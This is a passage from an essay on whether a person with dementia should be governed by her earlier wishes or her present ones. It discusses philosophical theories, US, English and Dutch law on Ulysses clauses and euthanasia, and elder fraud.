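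*Advance decisions in dementia* bases a claim to present autonomy on the "sense of liberty" that autonomy provides. This claim could cover someone who enjoys making choices but cannot give reasons for them. It would support letting Ruth pick her own dinner, or carry some cash and spend it as she likes. It would lend little support to a $20,000 transfer, because she can feel free without risking most of her savings.

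### Did Ruth change her mind, or did the disease change it?

Franklin-Hall agrees with Jaworska that present values count, but denies that they exclude past ones. On Jaworska's view, a person's past values have no bearing on what is good for her as long as she can still value or care about anything, but they count again once she can't. Suppose Ms. Bell stops caring about the heirlooms at eighty-five but still cares about making people happy, and by eighty-eight she no longer cares about anything. Keeping the heirlooms in the family would then be irrelevant to her interests for three years and become relevant again afterward. That is very odd, and it would be even odder for Claire, who could foresee this, to let her mother give everything away in the meantime.

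In his other example, Ms. Henderson tithed to her church for years and meant to continue for life, but dementia has taken away her understanding of that commitment. On Jaworska's view, whether she still has an interest in the donations depends on whether she cares about anything else, such as her garden. It should surely depend on her relation to the church.

Franklin-Hall then has to explain why past values don't count for everyone. A man who decided at six that he would ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday has no reason to do it at fifty if the idea no longer appeals to him. Franklin-Hall argues that valuing something involves a judgment about what is worthwhile, and that a later judgment replaces an earlier one because the person has revised it. Someone who lets an old ideal fade while busy with other things has still revised it, even without thinking it through, provided she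 could understand what she was leaving behind. Franklin-Hall calls her "answerable" for the change, meaning that it would make sense to ask her why she changed her mind.

Dementia can take away that understanding. The philosopher Dennis McKerlie writes that the patient then "did not change her mind, the disease changed her mind". Franklin-Hall concludes that such a person never revised her old value, so it is still hers, along with whatever she has come to care about since.

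Franklin-Hall's distinction improves on the one Jongsma draws between losing a value and choosing to change it. It also accommodates Sergeant's example of Carl, who lost his reason for refusing life-extending care when a car crash erased some of his memories. Franklin-Hall can agree that Carl's new decision should stand, because Carl can still understand why he once felt as he did if someone tells him, and is therefore answerable for disagreeing now.

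Sergeant also imagines that Carl develops Alzheimer's disease instead of having the accident. He forgets his grandmother, listens to the birds and reads the newspaper, and says, "things are simpler now, but I've learned to enjoy the experiences I have left." Sergeant thinks both Carls deserve the same treatment because neither chose to forget. On Franklin-Hall's view, the second Carl's treatment depends on whether he can still understand his old reason. His remark suggests he can compare his life now with his life before, so he may well be answerable too. An agent couldn't settle this from the diagnosis. Franklin-Hall says that in all but the most severe cases, someone needs to have talked to the person about her former outlook.

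Franklin-Hall suggests a thought experiment for cases where past and present values conflict. Claire would imagine her mother as she was just before the illness, watching the present Ms. Bell hand a vase to a neighbour and sympathising with her pleasure. Claire would then ask what her mother would want if she knew she was about to take that woman's place. Her mother might want to keep two or three pieces for the family and let the rest go.

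This gives the earlier woman the last word. Franklin-Hall admits that it may seem so, but sees no alternative, since only someone unimpaired can consider both points of view. Dresser raises the more practical worry that an agent can easily imagine the earlier person agreeing with the agent. Claire says she is not eager to inherit the heirlooms, but many children in her position would be.

A simpler rule would be to honour past values unless they conflict with present ones. Ms. Henderson's church would get its money, because that conflicts with nothing she now cares about, and Ms. Bell could keep giving things away. Franklin-Hall rejects this rule because he doubts that the slightest present value always outweighs the most important past one, and he seems right. But people could use the rule to settle many small financial decisions without having to imagine a conversation that can't take place.

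### Carter's search for authentic preferences

Sergeant and Carter both want agents to use substituted judgment, but to base it on the person as she is now. Sergeant would have the agent work out what she would want today if she had the capacity to express it. He argues that autonomy comes in degrees. On a standard account by the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, an autonomous decision requires understanding, voluntariness and intention, and a person can have more or less of each. A capacity assessment sets a cut-off on this scale, often arbitrarily. Someone below the cut-off may struggle with words or working memory and still know what she cares about.

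Carter proposes replacing the choice between autonomy and beneficence with the single principle of determining what the person would authentically prefer. Carter adapts the philosopher John Christman's account, in which a preference is authentic if the person would not deeply repudiate it after reflecting on it in a variety of circumstances. Christman says this reflection need not actually take place, and Carter infers that someone else can do it for a person who no longer can.

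The agent first collects the evidence, including any directive, the reasons given in it, and what the person has said and done since. If nothing suggests that she has changed, her earlier preferences stand. If something does, the agent imagines her as she is now, with dementia, but able to reflect on both the old preference and the new one. The agent sets aside temporary influences, such as a craving or a delirium, and any preferences she would feel alienated from, then chooses what a reasonable person with the remaining preferences would choose. Different agents may reach different answers, but Carter thinks the process still protects the patient from domination, or exposure to someone else's arbitrary will, because the decision follows her own understanding of her interests.

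Carter concludes that Margo should get her antibiotics, because she is content every day and shows no sign of wanting to die. But the method doesn't always favour the present. Suppose Margo had also signed an order refusing resuscitation. If her only reason was that she did not want to live with dementia, the agent might overrule it. If she had also said that resuscitation was unlikely to work on a frail body and that she wanted to die peacefully, the order should stand, because nothing suggests that her attitude to pain and risk has changed.

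The method is easy to apply to the wire transfer. One frightened instruction after a phone call is very weak evidence of Ruth's settled outlook, especially if she still checks her purse every evening. A wish about the house that she repeats for six months is much stronger evidence. Even so, Christman required that people be able to reflect without "constriction, pathology, or manipulation", and Carter has to relax the condition about pathology for the method to work in dementia. The condition about manipulation should stay. Setting aside temporary influences may not be enough to rule out manipulation, because Ruth's dependence on her carer could last for the rest of her life.

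A more general difficulty is that the ability to reflect might change what Margo wants. She might start to worry again about how her life as a whole will look. Carter accepts that this is conceivable but tells the agent to ignore it, because Margo will never regain the ability and shows no such worry now. This is a reasonable rule of evidence, but it limits what the imagined reflection can add, since the agent may not attribute to Margo any concern she doesn't already show. For someone as steadily happy as Margo, the method comes close to inferring her preferences from her behaviour alone.

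Sergeant treats the final stage of dementia separately. When nobody can interpret a person's values any longer, he would let a directive inform the decision, but would have the agent carry it out only if it fits the person's present interests. His view is close to Dresser's in this stage.

### Is she still the same person?

All these arguments assume that the earlier wish and the present request belong to the same person, which some philosophers question. The best-known modern theory behind their doubts is Derek Parfit's, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit starts from direct psychological connections, such as remembering an experience, acting on an earlier intention, or keeping a belief or character trait. A person at one time is "strongly connected" to a person at another if they share at least half as many direct connections as hold from one day to the next in nearly every actual person's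 life. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections, so it can link an adult to a childhood she has forgotten.

If personal identity consists in such a chain, and dementia breaks it, the person who wrote the directive no longer exists, and her instructions would apply to somebody else. Ruth can refuse antibiotics for herself, but on this view she has no more right to refuse them for the later patient than for the woman in the next bed.

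On Parfit's definition, however, a slow disease takes a long time to break the chain. Ruth on Tuesday keeps nearly all the habits and attachments she had on Monday, even if she loses a few every month. The chain breaks only when fewer than half the usual links carry over from one day to the next. Most conflicts between past and present wishes arise well before then. As Franklin-Hall notes, a person can lose a value while keeping enough memory and personality that it would be hard to deny she is the same person.

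In *Deciding for Others* (1989), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock accept for the sake of argument that personal identity depends on psychological continuity, and ask how much continuity it requires. They favour a low threshold, partly because promises, contracts and responsibility for past actions all depend on people remaining the same people through great changes. On this view, brain damage severe enough to end one person's existence will usually leave too little mental life for another person to exist in her place. The patient may still feel pain and pleasure, which others must take into account. But in such cases there is no second person with a competing right to govern her own life, so the earlier person's wishes can keep some authority, much as a will does after a death.

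In *Human Identity and Bioethics*, the philosopher David DeGrazia thinks that we are essentially living human animals rather than persons, meaning beings with complex mental lives. A human animal is a person for part of its life, as it is a child for part of its life. Ruth's body has been alive since before she was born, so on this view the same individual signed the power of attorney and now asks for meat.

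In *That was just your life*, Vulliermet and Kenis (2024) describe a case that supports the view that the same individual persists through dementia. Mrs. G., who had dementia, was mute and did not interact with her husband, but she improved greatly after taking an anti-dementia drug. It is easier to believe that she had been there all along than that the drug brought back a woman who had ceased to exist, as a strict psychological view might imply. Vulliermet and Kenis distinguish being the same individual from having the same conception of who one is, which dementia can change a great deal. Auguste Deter, the first patient with Alzheimer's disease, used to say "I have lost myself". Since she still existed to say this, she was presumably describing the loss of her conception of who she was.

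Even if Ruth is the same individual, it doesn't follow that her earlier wishes should govern. DeGrazia treats as a separate question what authority old plans have over someone who doesn't remember making them and no longer cares about them. If a man wanted to ride a roller coaster when he was six but doesn't want to at fifty, his childhood wish gives him no reason to ride it.

### Who owns the savings?

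The claim that Ruth is a new person looks much weaker when she wants to spend money, because the savings and the house would not be hers. If the old Ruth has in effect died, her pension should stop, and her children should arguably inherit the house now, so the new Ruth would be living in their property. An argument meant to protect a woman with severe dementia would leave her penniless.

She would also have no agent. The old Ruth chose someone to manage her affairs, and a power of attorney ends when the principal dies. The new Ruth has never appointed anyone and can't do so now. If the old choice of agent doesn't bind her, the agent has no authority to either refuse or send the wire transfer. The new Ruth doesn't own the bank account, so her instruction to empty it has no more force than a stranger's.

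A defender could say that property rules are conventions, and that the law can sensibly assign the savings to whoever continues the old Ruth's body. Authority over a person's body seems less a matter of convention, since nobody may refuse medical treatment on behalf of an unwilling stranger. So the new Ruth could keep the money without being bound by the old Ruth's instructions about antibiotics. This position is respectable, but it implies that the difference in identity doesn't settle who gets the savings or on what terms. The law could also give the new Ruth the savings subject to the old Ruth's instructions, as with money in a trust.

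Parfit's theory suggests the milder claim that an earlier wish loses authority gradually as psychological connections weaken. This avoids the sudden change of owner. But if ownership worked the same way, Ruth would own a smaller share of her house every year, which nobody believes. If she keeps full ownership while the connections weaken, something else must explain why the house is still hers, and the obvious explanation is that she is still the woman who bought it.

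### Meat for dinner

Suppose Ruth lacks the capacity to decide about her dinner, and she still asks for meat after someone reminds her that she never ate it. Dresser's argument supports giving it to her, because she will enjoy it and may be upset without it. The argument requires only that she can feel pleasure and distress, so it applies even in the last stages of dementia. But it would equally support serving her soya meatballs if she liked them just as much. The argument from a sense of liberty requires only slightly more, that she feels the difference between getting her choice and being overruled.

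Jaworska's argument requires that Ruth can value things, or at least care about them. A craving for meat doesn't show that she can, but a complaint might. If Ruth says that getting a separate plate is humiliating, she is expressing a value that soya meatballs on a separate plate won't satisfy. Even if she only craves meat, Jaworska would not let her old vegetarianism decide the matter while she still values other things. Sergeant would agree, and both would leave the cook to consider Ruth's present values and comfort, which probably favour the meat.

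Carter's method requires a stable pattern of preferences, which is less than full-blown valuing but more than a capacity to suffer. A single request after Ruth smells a neighbour's bacon is weak evidence of a stable preference. If she asks every day for a month and is content afterwards, the preference is probably settled. If she cries when she learns what she has eaten, the old conviction is probably still part of her.

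Franklin-Hall gives the cook the most reason to hesitate. If Ruth still understands why she gave up meat but no longer cares, she has revised that value and the cook can serve her meat. If she no longer understands, the answer depends on what kind of conviction it was. Franklin-Hall thinks that ordinary moral standards don't seem to apply to people who are no longer accountable for their conduct, but that personal ideals can still apply. His example is a man who thinks it important to stay faithful to his wedding vows even if he forgets that he is married. If Ruth thought eating meat was wrong in the way stealing is, she may have little at stake now. If she wanted no animal ever to die for her, whatever happened to her mind, she has more at stake, though the cook would still have to weigh that against her pleasure in the meal.

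The argument from personal identity depends only on a break in psychological continuity, not on whether the person is suffering or can still value things. A woman who can ask for meat and follow a reminder that she never used to eat it is almost certainly still Ruth. By the time that continuity has broken, she may only be able to open her mouth for a spoon. Her hunger would then be the reason to feed her, whether or not she was still Ruth.

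## Can people bind their later selves?

Suppose Ruth did write at sixty that nobody should serve her meat, even if she begged for it. She now begs for it and lacks the capacity to decide. Philosophers disagree about whether the cook should hold her to the instruction, and legislatures disagree about similar ones.

Ruth's instruction is a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, in which a person asks others to act against her later objection. Besides stating what she wants, as in an ordinary advance directive, she states what others should do if she stops wanting it. *The Limits of Advance Directives in Maintaining Autonomy* (Kollisch, Santulli and Bernat, 2021) traces the name to the *Odyssey*, where Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast before they pass the Sirens and orders them not to release him even if he begs.

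### When an incapacitated person objects

In New York, a patient can block her health care agent's decision even after a clinician has found that she lacks capacity. Under section 2983 of the Public Health Law, *Determination of lack of capacity to make health care decisions*, her objection to the finding or to the agent's decision prevails unless a court determines that she lacks capacity. The clinician must record the finding in writing, with an opinion on the cause, extent and probable duration of the incapacity. A second clinician must confirm it before anyone withholds or withdraws life-sustaining treatment. Someone must also tell the patient about the finding, orally and in writing, if there is any indication that she could understand.

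The rule mostly puts the burden of going to court on people who want to override the patient, who only has to object. Once a court has found incapacity, the agent can go back to following her earlier wish, so the rule does not amount to a preference for her present request. Few families will go to court over a flu vaccine, so her objection to a minor treatment will usually be final.

In California, a health care agent loses the authority to enforce the principal's earlier wish when she resists it, which is when she most needs someone to enforce it. *Probate Code section 4684* requires the agent to follow the principal's instructions and other known wishes. But under *Probate Code section 4689*, the agent has no authority to make a decision to which the principal objects, and the section does not require her to have capacity when she objects. The matter is then governed by whatever law would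 apply if there were no power of attorney, which can mean asking a court.

Utah's rule, in force since January 2026, can resolve many disputes without a court. Under the Utah Code's *Notice of finding of lack of capacity* (2025), a person can object to a finding of incapacity by telling a health care professional, in writing, or by any other act that makes the objection clear. Clinicians must then treat her as having capacity unless she withdraws the objection, a court rules against her, an emergency requires a prompt decision, or a second, independent examiner confirms the finding. The second opinion is not enough if she is asking for life-sustaining treatment that others want to withhold. If Dworkin's Margo lived in Utah, contested the finding and asked for antibiotics, her doctors could not refuse them just because a second examiner agreed that she lacked capacity.

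In English law, under the Mental Capacity Act, a valid advance refusal of treatment binds doctors, while an advance request for treatment is only evidence of what the patient wanted. But a refusal stops being valid if the patient has since done something clearly inconsistent with the refusal remaining her fixed decision. The Act requires capacity for a formal withdrawal but does not mention it in the clause about inconsistent behaviour, so a patient's behaviour might invalidate a refusal that she no longer has the capacity to withdraw.

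### Agreeing in advance to be overruled

The Vermont Statutes' *Authority and obligations of health care providers, health care facilities* bars anyone from giving or withholding health care over the principal's present objection, even if she lacks capacity. One main exception is for emergencies in which she would die or suffer serious, irreversible injury without care within 24 hours. The other is for people who agreed in advance to have such objections overridden, in what the Vermont Department of Mental Health's *Advance Directives for Health Care Q and A* calls a "Ulysses Clause".

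The Code of Virginia's *Health care decisions in the event of patient protest* also lets an agent override a patient's protest if the patient authorised this in her directive. The two states require quite different safeguards.

| Safeguard | Vermont | Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Check on the principal when she signs | A clinician affirms that she seemed to understand the treatment. A lawyer, ombudsman, patient representative or court designee explains the clause and affirms that she seemed free from duress and undue influence | One listed professional who knows her, such as a doctor, psychologist or clinical social worker, attests to her capacity and understanding |
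| What she must write | Which treatments the clause covers, that she wants or refuses them even over her later objection, and that she is waiving a right | That her agent may make the decision in question even over her later protest |
| The agent | Accepts the responsibility in writing | No written acceptance required |
| Check when she objects | Two clinicians find that she lacks capacity | She cannot make an informed decision, and her doctor documents that the care is medically appropriate |
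| Withholding life-prolonging care | The clause can cover it | Not allowed over her protest |

Vermont also makes the clause hard to revoke. Under the Vermont Statutes' *Amendment, suspension, and revocation*, a person must have capacity to revoke a Ulysses clause, though she can revoke the rest of her directive without it, for example by tearing it up. The heavy formalities at signing make sense, since a mistake made then may be impossible to correct later.

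In Virginia, an agent can sometimes override a patient's protest even if she never gave permission for this in advance. The decision must follow her known values and earlier preferences, or her best interests if nobody knows them. An ethics committee, or two doctors from outside the case, must find it acceptable. The agent cannot use this route to withhold life-prolonging care or to admit her to a mental health facility. The rule helps a patient who never expected to refuse her insulin, but a patient who gave no advance permission still has no absolute right to object. She can, however, dismiss her agent by protesting against the agent's authority, unless she gave up that right in her directive.

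Utah lets people bind themselves with far fewer safeguards. The optional form in the Utah Legislature's *Health Care Decisions Act Amendments* (2025) includes a line that a person can initial to let her agent place her in a nursing home for more than 100 days, even if her needs could be met elsewhere and she objects. Appointing an agent requires one witness, who must reasonably believe she is acting voluntarily and knowingly. No clinician or lawyer has to explain the line to her. Losing one's home seems at least as serious as taking an unwanted pill, so it is odd that Vermont requires so much more help for someone agreeing in advance to the pill. Utah's legislature was more cautious about psychiatry, and left out the national model law's option to make mental health directives that people could not revoke during a crisis.

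Directives about food can also fail because carers refuse to follow them, whether or not the patient objects. Pope and colleagues describe Nora Harris, an Oregon woman with Alzheimer's disease whose husband asked her care home to stop spoon-feeding her. The home refused, and a court sided with it, citing a state requirement to offer residents adequate meals and help with eating. Her directive had mentioned feeding tubes but not spoon-feeding. Kollisch and colleagues found no American law that requires carers to withhold food by mouth at a patient's earlier request, and they report that nursing homes' lawyers routinely advise against doing so.

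Pope and colleagues think better drafting can solve much of this. They believe that a gesture towards food from a patient without capacity has no legal effect in most states, and that a Ulysses clause can achieve the same result in the rest. This looks optimistic under the New York and California statutes, which don't require capacity for an objection or provide for an advance waiver of the right to object. A court might still have to decide whether opening one's mouth for a spoon counts as an objection.

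These statutes all concern health care, so Ruth could not use them to bind herself about her savings. An irrevocable trust, an older device from property law, would bind her more tightly. She could put the money in the trust and have a trustee pay her bills and decide whether to release larger sums. If she later asked for $20,000 for the man on the phone, the trustee could refuse, whether or not she had capacity. The drawback is that Ruth would give up control while she can still manage her money, whereas a Vermont Ulysses clause takes effect only after two clinicians have found that she lacks capacity.

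### Self-binding in psychiatry

Psychiatrists have more experience with Ulysses contracts than dementia doctors do. Kollisch and colleagues report that the contracts are used most often in bipolar disorder, in which mania can leave a person euphoric, convinced that nothing is wrong and unwilling to accept treatment. Someone who has had several episodes may know how the next will begin. While well, she can ask her doctors to treat her when it does, even if she objects then.

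Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008, and they now fall under the Compulsory Mental Health Care Act, in force since 2020. The patient draws up the document with the clinician responsible for her care. She describes the circumstances in which she wants compulsory care, such as several nights without sleep followed by reckless spending, and states which kinds of care she accepts and for how long. A psychiatrist who is not treating her must confirm that she has capacity. If the circumstances arise and she refuses help, a judge must still approve the compulsory care before anyone can impose it.

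*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel et al., 2021) is a study from Britain, where no equivalent statute exists. It analyses written answers from 565 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Of these, 463 (82%) endorsed self-binding directives, 37 (7%) were ambivalent and 65 (12%) rejected them. Among the supporters, 411 (89%) said their main reason was that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. Those who rejected the directives cited practical difficulties, human rights, and the possibility that their thinking during an episode was valid.

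These numbers are striking because the respondents were the people who would be restrained. But they had chosen to answer an online survey and write about the question, so they may have been unusually interested in planning ahead. Endorsing the idea is also easier than signing a document that lets a particular doctor inject you. The reasons seem more informative than the percentage. Most supporters were describing a change they had lived through, and judged afterwards that their decisions during it did not represent them.

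### Does the argument carry over to dementia?

Someone who writes a directive to override her wishes in advanced dementia will never be able to judge afterwards whether it was right. A woman treated for mania under her own directive, by contrast, will usually recover within weeks or months. She can then approve of the treatment or revoke the directive, so she suffers from a mistaken one only once. Kollisch and colleagues describe a directive against feeding by mouth as a type of Ulysses contract whose medical and legal status remains untested in dementia.

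A person who signs an advance directive about dementia also knows less about what she is planning for, because she has never lived with advanced dementia. Mania can surprise people too, but rarely after several episodes. A person with bipolar disorder returns to her old values between episodes, so others can easily see each episode as an interruption. A person with dementia may never return to them, and her new outlook may last for ten years.

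Self-binding can't depend entirely on recovery. Suppose a woman's doctors treat her mania as she instructed, and she dies of an unrelated heart attack before she recovers. She never approves of the treatment afterward, yet it seems no less justified. Her approval would have been evidence that the directive expressed what she really wanted, but the authority to treat her came from the decision she made beforehand. Dworkin's example of the Jehovah's Witness suggested something similar about expected regret.

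If recovery matters mainly because it provides evidence of a person's wishes and a chance to correct mistakes, a self-binding directive for dementia has to provide both in other ways. People in the early stages often keep enough capacity to reread what they wrote and confirm it every few months. An instruction someone has confirmed six times since her diagnosis is much better evidence than one she signed at fifty. People can also make their instructions specific. The Dartmouth Dementia Directive, an American form that Kollisch and colleagues describe, lets a person choose different care for different stages and indicate whether others should follow her instructions even if she later expresses the opposite.

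The chance to correct mistakes also depends on what the directive asks others to do. If an agent refuses to wire Ruth's savings, someone can still reconsider next week. If doctors withhold antibiotics from Margo and she dies, the decision can't be reversed. So the fact that the person won't recover is a weaker objection to binding directives about money than to binding directives that lead to death. Some financial refusals might be irreversible too, such as refusing to let Ruth pay for a last trip to see her sister.

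### The 2016 euthanasia case in The Hague

On 22 April 2016, a geriatrician ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia in a Dutch nursing home. *Mutatis mutandis on euthanasia and advanced dementia in the Netherlands* recounts how five bodies ruled on the case over the next four years.

The woman had learned in 2012 that she had Alzheimer's disease, and she soon signed a written request for euthanasia. Her mother had dementia and had spent years in a home, and the woman was determined not to live in one. But she wrote that she wanted to die while she was still at least partly competent. In 2015 she revised the request, asking for euthanasia when she herself thought the time was right. When she entered the nursing home in March 2016, she could no longer make that judgment. She was often distressed and frequently said she wanted to die. At other times, when the subject came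 up, she said it was too soon.

The doctor spoke to the family, consulted other doctors and concluded that the woman was suffering unbearably. She did not discuss the plan with her patient, who she believed could not understand it. She put a sedative in the woman's coffee and later injected more. While the doctor was giving the lethal drug, the woman pulled back and tried to get up. Her relatives held her while the doctor finished giving it.

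A regional committee that reviews reported euthanasia cases decided that the doctor had not met the legal requirements. It found the written request unclear and thought she should have stopped when her patient moved, because the woman might have been resisting. A disciplinary tribunal reprimanded her. Prosecutors then charged her with murder. DutchNews.nl's *Supreme Court clears euthanasia doctor of murdering severe dementia patient* (2020) reports their argument that she should have done more to establish that her patient wanted to go through with euthanasia. The family supported the doctor, as Alzheimer Europe's *Scope of euthanasia expanded in Dutch law* notes. In 2019 a district court acquitted her, reasoning that the woman was too impaired to have a coherent wish about dying, so the doctor did not need to ask her.

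The case reached the Supreme Court through an unusual appeal "in the interest of the law", which could clarify the rules but not reverse the acquittal. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands' *Procurator General of the Supreme Court brings appeal in cassation* explains that doctors were uncertain because prevailing medical opinion seemed stricter than the euthanasia statute. It also gives the main argument for honouring written euthanasia requests. The legislature wanted to protect people who, while competent, had made such a request to avoid ending up in hopeless suffering. If they had to confirm the request later, it would fail in the situation for which they wrote it.

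On 21 April 2020 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld the acquittal and struck down the disciplinary sanction. The court's *Summary, conclusion* (2020) confirms that a doctor may comply with a written request for euthanasia from a patient with advanced dementia. The patient must have made the request while she could still express her will, she must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, and at least two doctors must agree. If the request is unclear, the doctor may interpret it using other evidence of what the patient meant. The doctor must also watch for signs against going ahead. *Dutch court approves euthanasia for people with dementia* (2020), by the French campaign group Alliance VITA, quotes the court's example of behaviour or remarks suggesting that the patient's condition does not match the situation she described.

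In November 2020 the review committees relaxed their guidance because of the ruling, as DutchNews.nl's *More room for doctors to grant euthanasia to deeply demented patients* (2020) reported. A doctor no longer has to agree on the time or method with a patient who cannot understand the conversation, and may give a sedative first if the patient is likely to become agitated.

The Dutch euthanasia society NVVE welcomed the ruling, telling the Associated Press (2020) that it should help doctors "to feel strengthened and supported". Many doctors were unhappy with the practice, and in 2017 more than two hundred had signed a newspaper advertisement declaring that they would not give a lethal injection to someone with advanced dementia who could not confirm the request. Kollisch and colleagues cite a survey in which 60% of Dutch citizens wanted euthanasia by advance directive to be available in dementia,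 but fewer than a quarter of doctors were willing to perform it. Cases remained very rare, with fewer than 20 between legalisation in 2002 and the 2019 trial (Medical Xpress, 2020). Cardinal Willem Eijk (2020) criticised the ruling in *Reaction on behalf of the Dutch Bishop's Conference on the supreme court's judgment*, suggesting that it might leave doctors more uncertain and fearing that it would do nothing to reduce euthanasia overall.

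The secret sedative seems to be the hardest part of the case to defend. A drug that calms a confused patient also removes her last chance to object, so the doctor cannot later treat her quietness as a sign of acceptance. Her movement is weak evidence either way, since a sedated person may pull away from a needle by reflex.

The written request was also a poor example of self-binding. The woman asked for euthanasia, but she did not ask anyone to carry it out over her objection, and she reserved the timing for herself. Her request would not have met Vermont's requirements for a Ulysses clause, which must state explicitly that the principal wants the treatment even if she objects at the time. (Euthanasia is illegal in Vermont.) A stronger case for binding would need a sentence like "Go ahead even if I say it is too soon." She may well have wanted that, but by 2016 nobody could ask her.

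### Will and preferences

In the approaches described so far, a person's present request loses authority when she loses capacity, although she may keep a right to object. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, challenges that assumption. Article 12 recognises that people with disabilities have legal capacity "on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". Legal capacity here means the standing to hold rights and make legally recognised decisions. The article explicitly includes equal rights to own and inherit property and to control one's own financial affairs. It also requires governments to support people in making decisions, and to provide safeguards that "respect the rights, will and preferences of the person" and protect against undue influence.

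In a 2014 commentary, the UN committee that monitors the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities told governments to replace systems in which one person decides for another with systems of support. If serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the committee says others should act on the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences rather than on her best interests. It favours advance planning, but thinks the person who writes a directive should choose when it takes effect, and that this should not depend on an assessment of her mental capacity. Few governments have gone this far. When the Netherlands ratified the treaty, it declared that the treaty still permits substitute decision-making. The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

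The treaty does not define "will" or "preferences", or explain what to do if they conflict. The psychiatrist George Szmukler proposes that a person's will consists of her deeply held and fairly stable beliefs, values and commitments, while her preferences are the desires she expresses in the moment. When they agree, as they usually do, others should leave her alone. When they conflict, he gives priority to the will, and would allow others to act against her preferences only to give effect to it. He would apply the same test to everyone, whether or not they have a psychiatric diagnosis.

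This fits bipolar disorder well. A woman in a manic episode who wants to give away her car may have a settled will to keep her job and pay her rent. Her self-binding directive is good evidence of that will. It also fits Ruth's wire transfer, since she prefers to send the money this morning but has a lasting commitment to keeping her savings safe. The committee would probably object because someone other than Ruth has to decide which of her wishes expresses her will, and relatives who dislike a request can easily call it a passing preference.

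The proposal is less helpful once dementia has changed what a person values. Oscar, the Swedish vegan, first asked for meat on impulse, and one could call that a preference. But if he goes on eating it contentedly for three years and no longer recognises his old conviction, it is hard to say that veganism is still his will. Szmukler's distinction between a momentary desire and a stable commitment is not enough to decide between an old commitment and a new one.

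*Wye Valley NHS Trust v B* (2015), an English case, shows how much weight a court can give to what an incapacitated person wants now. Mr B was 73 and had a long-standing mental illness, diabetes and a severely infected leg. He would soon die without an amputation, quite possibly within days, but might live for a few years if he had one. He refused the operation. He heard the voices of angels and the Virgin Mary, said he was not afraid of dying, and lacked the capacity to decide about the amputation. The hospital asked the Court of Protection whether surgeons could lawfully operate anyway.

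Mr Justice Peter Jackson met Mr B in hospital, then ruled that the amputation would not be in his best interests. He rejected the idea that a person's wishes automatically count for less because he lacks capacity. They may deserve anything from little weight to a great deal, depending on the case. He also declined to dismiss Mr B's religious beliefs as mere symptoms, since after so many years they had become part of who Mr B was. Forcing the operation on a fiercely independent man would have taken away his remaining independence and dignity and left him with a life he did not want.

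The judge reached this result under a best-interests test, without any rule that the present objection must prevail. The case is therefore encouraging for people in Mr B's position but hard to rely on, because another judge could weigh another patient's refusal differently. There was also no clear conflict between Mr B's present and earlier wishes. His refusal fitted beliefs he had held for years, so in Szmukler's terms his will and his preferences agreed. If he had written at fifty that surgeons should save his life whatever the voices told him, the court would have had to weigh that as well. The Mental Capacity Act requires decision-makers to consider both past and present wishes, especially written statements made with capacity, but it doesn't rank past wishes above present ones or the reverse.

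## What should an agent do when the principal wants to pay a scammer?

An agent can usually decide about Ruth's wire transfer without settling whether her past or present wishes should prevail. If the man on the phone is a fraudster, sending him $20,000 would defeat both her earlier settled wish and her present aim of keeping her savings safe.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe, with no time for anyone to warn him. Mill generally opposed interfering with adults for their own good, but he thought a bystander could seize this man without really infringing his liberty, since "he does not desire to fall into the river". Similarly, Ruth doesn't desire to give her savings to a thief. If the bridge is only risky, Mill thought the bystander should warn the man and let him choose, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated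 to think properly. An agent who merely suspects a fraud therefore has less justification for refusing to pay than one who is nearly sure.

A false belief best explains this request, out of the four causes of conflict. The caller is also pressuring Ruth, but the pressure works only because she believes the lie. Her disease probably hasn't changed how much she cares about her savings, since a call about losing them would not frighten her if she had stopped caring. Dworkin and Dresser disagree about Margo's antibiotics, but neither gives an agent a reason to send Ruth's money to a scammer.

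Knowable Magazine's *When scammers target seniors* (2026) describes a real case much like Ruth's. Jane Isay, a former book editor then 81 and living independently, rang a number that had appeared on her computer screen. A man told her that thieves were about to take $35,000 from her account and that she should withdraw the money so his people could keep it safe. He warned her not to ring the bank and had her leave her phone on so he could direct her. The first branch she visited didn't have enough cash. At the second, the head teller passed her a note saying that she was being scammed and that the bank had called the police. Isay was trying to protect her money throughout, and the only thing she didn't know was that she was being scammed.

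### How many people believe such callers?

In 2025, Americans aged 60 and over filed 201,266 complaints with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center and reported losing $7.7 billion (FBI, 2026). Their losses were 59% higher than the year before, according to HousingWire. The average loss was $38,500, and more than 12,400 people lost over $100,000.

These figures cover only the people who complained. AARP, the American organisation for older people, points out that many victims don't report a fraud because they are too embarrassed or think the money has gone for good. The true total is uncertain, but Knowable Magazine quotes a Federal Trade Commission estimate that older Americans lost up to $119.5 billion in 2025, about fifteen times what they reported to the FBI.

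Complaints also can't show how many people would believe a scammer who called them. To find out, researchers at Rush University in Chicago and the FINRA Investor Education Foundation staged a mock scam, described in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023). Posing as a fictitious "US Retirement Protection Task Force", they contacted 644 people in a long-running study of ageing. The participants were 86 years old on average, and 82 had dementia. The researchers sent each person two letters about suspicious activity on a file linked to their Social Security and Medicare benefits, and also emailed those with an email address on record. A live agent then tried to phone everyone twice.

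Most people neither answered nor rang the number in the letter. Of the 203 who did, 97 were sceptical and gave no information. The other 106, or 16.4% of the whole group, went along with the agent, and nearly three-quarters of them gave personal information. Yu and colleagues think a real scammer would succeed more often by impersonating an agency that exists. But they counted someone as going along even if she only confirmed that she had not changed her account, which is a much smaller step than wiring $20,000.

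Only 15 of those 106 people had dementia. Among the people the agent reached, those with dementia seemed more likely to go along (15 of 19, compared with 91 of 184 without dementia), though 19 is a small sample. Because about half of the people without dementia also went along, believing the caller is weak evidence that Ruth lacks capacity to manage her money.

### Money trouble before a diagnosis

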